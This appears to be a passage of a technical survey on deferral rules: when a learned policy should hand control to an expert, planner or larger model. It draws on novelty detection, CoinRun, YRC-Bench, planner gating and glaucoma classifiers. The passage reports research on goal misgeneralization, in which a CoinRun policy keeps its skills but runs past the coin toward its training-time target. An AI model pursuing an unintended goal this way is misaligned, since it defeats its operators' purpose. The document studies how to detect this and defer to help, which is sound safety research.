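A correct novelty alarm predicts failure better on some tasks than on others. An unfamiliar box raised the failure rate from 9% to 59%, so recognizing one was useful, even though the scores didn't predict which attempts would fail. *SAFE* cites success rates of 80–90% for vision-language-action models on tasks they were trained on and 30–60% on new ones. A new task is a good reason to watch the robot more closely, but a detector that stopped the robot on every new task would also prevent the 30–60% of attempts that would have succeeded.

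## Do novelty alarms make an agent ask for help at the right moment?

An alarm that correctly predicts failure can be useless if help arrives too late or if the helper would do no better than the policy. A deferral rule determines at every step whether the policy or the helper acts, so it needs more than a score that ranks situations well.

### What a deferral rule has to get right

For a single decision, the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) weighs the expert's advantage against the cost of a request. The system should defer when

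expected loss of the policy > expected loss of the expert + cost of asking

Suppose the policy's expected loss in an unfamiliar state is 10, the expert's is 9, and asking for help adds 2. Asking then raises the total expected loss to 11, however high the novelty score. If the expert's expected loss is instead 1, asking lowers the total to 3. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) likewise argues that uncertainty justifies deferral only where the expert does better than the model.

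A policy's loss includes the later consequences of its actions. If a robot can't undo a mistake, help may be useless unless it arrives before the mistake.

The rule must also specify when the policy takes control back. The simplest way is to recompute the score at every step and return control when the score falls below the threshold. If the score hovers near the threshold, control may switch back and forth many times, which a second computer program can handle but a human driver can't. An engineer can reduce the switching by setting a lower threshold for returning control than for requesting help.

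### Reading a deferral curve

A *deferral curve* plots average reward against the share of steps on which the policy asks for help. Each alarm threshold gives one point on the curve. If one rule for asking earns more reward than another at the same share, its requests were better timed. This comparison doesn't require deciding how much extra reward would justify a request for help.

The natural baseline is an agent that asks for help at random, with the same probability at every step, and it can be hard to beat. Suppose a robot has taken a wrong turn and help on any one of the next 20 steps would correct it. Asking with 10% probability at each step gives an 88% chance of at least one request in time (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). If help works on only one step, the chance is 10%. A detector can therefore improve most on random asking when the window for useful help is short.

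### A coin in the wrong place

In *goal misgeneralization*, a policy keeps its skills in unfamiliar conditions but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, but in the test levels it could be anywhere the character could reach. The policy still avoided the dangers but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

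Moving right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in training, so the reward did not favor the second goal over the first. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the policy to find them anywhere.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether requests for help could solve the problem without such retraining. They trained one policy with the coin at the far right and a second, the expert, with the coin in random places. The first policy then played 1,000 test levels with each rule for when to ask for help. Whenever it asked, the expert chose the action for that step. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, and any other outcome earned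 0.

Five of the rules asked for help when the policy was uncertain about its action, as indicated by signs such as a low top probability or high entropy. They performed about equally well and all improved on playing without help, but they did significantly worse than asking at random. The policy asked mostly at the far-right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when the coin came into view.

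Trinh and colleagues then applied Deep SVDD, which measures how far from a fixed center a trained network maps an input. On raw images, it barely beat the action-based rules, possibly because the coin covers so few pixels. On the policy's embedding, it did better and roughly matched random asking. Its requests were spread over the whole level but did not correlate with the appearance of the coin. The detector may therefore have done well for the same reason as random asking, by bringing in the expert early enough to steer toward the coin.

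### Did the policy represent the coin at all?

To find out how much better a rule could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two rules directly on the test levels, with access to the expert. Both far outperformed asking at random, and even the expert playing alone. With the rule that received the raw image, the agent asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. With the rule that received the policy's embedding, the agent asked on 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, and it tended to ask near ledges, where the expert could choose a better jump.

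Trinh and colleagues infer that the embedding doesn't represent the coin. If so, no method that uses only this embedding could detect that the coin has moved. This explanation fits an earlier result from Langosco and colleagues, who found that whether an image contained a coin made no discernible difference to the policy's estimates of future reward.

However, a rule may not use all the information available to it. Asking for help near ledges worked well, so training may never have led the second rule to use the coin. The lower rate of requests when the coin was present could even reflect some information about the coin, or about scenery that tends to appear with it. A more direct test would train a classifier to recognize the coin from the embedding.

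The policy's behavior is also ambiguous. Langosco and colleagues found that it missed the coin less often than it would have missed an invisible one, which suggests the coin had some influence. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard policy collected 59.13% of the moved coins, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. According to the paper, the policy's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference.

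The information might also be present in an earlier layer but lost by the second-to-last layer, which Trinh and colleagues used. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a policy trained to find cheese that was always near the top-right corner of a maze. In new mazes, the policy sometimes ignored the cheese and went to the corner. Yet 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network tracked the cheese's location. Replacing their values with values from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the policy's most likely action at a key junction in 40% of mazes, compared with 11% when the values came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. This is only indirect evidence about CoinRun, because the maze policy often did go to the cheese.

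Deep SVDD could also fail to flag a moved coin that the embedding does represent. Every training level contained a coin, so only its position away from the wall is new. Deep SVDD uses a single distance over the whole embedding, which may hardly change when two familiar features appear in a new combination.

The experiment is strong evidence that these alarms came at the wrong moments, but it is less clear why. An engineer who assumes that the embedding doesn't encode the coin would retrain the policy, while one who suspects the detector could first try running it on earlier layers or using a different score.

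### The same question in 19 environments

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces YRC-Bench, a benchmark for rules that both hand over control and take it back. It covers three grid worlds, eleven video games and five simulated robot-arm tasks. The test versions are larger or harder, or contain new objects. One of the video games is CoinRun, whose test version has harder levels rather than a moved coin.

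For each step on which the expert acts, the score subtracts a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step. If the expert earns 10 over 100 steps, that average is 0.1. At α = 0.5, a rollout that earns 10 and has the expert act on 20 steps scores 10 − 20 × 0.05 = 9, while leaving all 100 steps to the expert scores 5. Danesh and colleagues plot the score against α and use the area under this curve to compare rules for asking for help.

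No rule was best in more than three of the 19 environments, and asking for help at random beat more sophisticated rules in several. The first result is less striking than it sounds because, with 23 methods compared, first places would be widely scattered even if most methods were equally good.

Scores based on the policy's logits did significantly better than Deep SVDD in ten environments. This comparison may be unfair to novelty detection. Danesh and colleagues ran Deep SVDD with its software library's default settings, and their appendix describes a rule that calls the expert when the anomaly score is *below* the threshold. Taken literally, that rule would make the agent ask for help in the most familiar states. This may only be an error in the description, but the result needs to be replicated before anyone uses it to reject novelty scores.

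Danesh and colleagues had to set the rules' thresholds without access to the expert or the test conditions, so they simulated the expert by having the fully trained policy help a partly trained copy of itself on the training tasks. Setting the thresholds under the real test conditions improved results only a little in most environments, but replacing the rules with ones trained under those conditions improved results greatly in 10 of the 19 environments. Poorly chosen thresholds therefore explain little of the gap. On a robot-arm task that involved packing boxes, the best ordinary rule scored 0.73, while even the worst rule trained under test conditions scored 0.83.

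Ordinary rules for deciding when to ask for help performed nearly as well as the trained ones in three environments. In one of them, a grid world with deadly lava, the novelty detector Deep SVDD was among the best methods when given both the policy's internal features and its action probabilities.

### Gates that call a planner or correct an action

Novelty scores have worked better for deciding when to switch to a more compute-intensive method. In *Think Fast, Plan Selectively*, Goh, Yang and Luan (2026) start with a planner that simulates hundreds of possible action sequences before every step. They train a small network to imitate the planner and use it by default. The planner takes over when the Mahalanobis distance of the current state's embedding exceeds a threshold, and the network resumes when the distance falls again.

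The baseline calls the planner on a fixed schedule, such as every fifth step. Like random asking, it ignores the state. The table compares the two at similar computing times per step where possible:

| Tasks | Novelty gate | Fixed schedule |
|---|---|---|
| DMControl, average return | 785 at 6.5 ms | 743 at 6.6 ms |
| ManiSkill2, success rate | 47% at 23.3 ms | 42% at 22.3 ms |
| ManiSkill2, more planning | 54% at 33.9 ms | 60% at 28.4 ms |
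| Meta-World, success rate | 85% at 12.2 ms | 86% at 10.7 ms |
| MyoSuite, success rate | 37% at 22.6 ms | 40% at 6.6 ms |

The gate outperformed the schedule at every comparable computing time on DMControl, a set of simulated walking, balancing and reaching tasks. On other tasks, the schedule often did as well or better. Goh and colleagues conclude that choosing when to plan matters most if only a few states need planning.

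The gate also adapts to disturbances, which a schedule can't do. When the researchers added noise, pushes and altered gravity on DMControl, the share of steps that used the planner rose from 18% to 45% at the same threshold. In one rollout, a sudden push raised the score, the planner acted for several steps, and then the small network resumed control.

Sun and colleagues use the same network, trained on expert actions, both to score a robot's proposed actions and to help correct suspicious ones before the robot carries them out. To test the scoring step, they altered some proposals. It flagged 76% of the altered proposals and 0.3% of the unaltered ones. It flagged only 34% of the altered proposals that repeated the previous one, but a repeated action is often still suitable.

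Averaged over three simulated tasks, one correction method raised the success rate from 44% to 63% when it corrected every proposal and to 65% when it corrected only flagged ones. A second method reached 60% and 59%, respectively. Most of the benefit therefore came from the correction. The gate, which flags proposals, left most good ones alone and saved computation. If a correction takes ten network evaluations and the gate takes two, correcting a fifth of proposals takes an average of 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 4 evaluations per proposal instead of 10. On a real robot, correction raised successes from 18 to 40 in 40 attempts to insert a charger, and from 2 to 22 in 30 attempts to serve a cup. Both gains appear to come from the version without the gate.

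### Uncertain diagnoses and language-model agents

Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, studied classifiers that detect glaucoma, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. Their deferral curves show the classifier's accuracy on the images it does not defer. Deferring images at random would leave this accuracy unchanged on average, so a rising curve is evidence of well-chosen deferrals.

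Accuracy rose as more images were deferred for three of five uncertainty measures. For two classifiers trained to defer, accuracy began to fall once one had deferred about 15% of images and the other about 40%. One of these classifiers had learned to defer mostly images that showed glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. Uncertainty measures also generally did better than the trained classifiers at selecting which blurred and noisy images to defer, but one measure, MC dropout, did poorly throughout. On photographs from an unfamiliar camera, no classifier was accurate enough for a meaningful comparison of deferral rules.

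*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) used uncertainty to decide when an agent should ask for help with household tasks in a text-based simulation. A small language model chose the actions and passed uncertain steps to a larger one. The small model alone succeeded in 68% of episodes, random requests raised this to 77%, and requests based on uncertainty raised it to 81%, with the larger model handling about 15% of steps. As in CoinRun, the requests came mostly late in the episodes, but many of the small model's errors were detours, such as revisiting the same room, which later help can still correct.

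### Why the same kind of alarm can succeed or fail

The CoinRun policy runs to the right without difficulty, so its action looks ordinary even when it is wrong. By contrast, a push that unbalances a simulated walker changes the state that the gate scores, and a distorted action changes the proposal that Sun and colleagues check. These gates catch errors that change what they measure, but they would probably miss a smooth, expert-like movement toward the wrong object.

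The helpers also differ in how often they can step in. A planner can take over for a single step at any time, using roughly 30 milliseconds of computation. A human operator needs time to understand the scene, and Trinh and colleagues leave open how long each period of help should last. A threshold that hands over a fifth of all steps may therefore be practical with a planner but would overwhelm a person.

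Goh and colleagues describe their gate as reactive because it detects an unusual state only after the robot has reached it. That is early enough if the planner can restore the walker's balance. For mistakes that no helper can undo, they suggest using the learned model of the environment to predict unusual states and start planning before the robot reaches them. Such a gate would still need a score that responds to the mistake. In CoinRun, even the detector whose input clearly showed the coin did not single it out.
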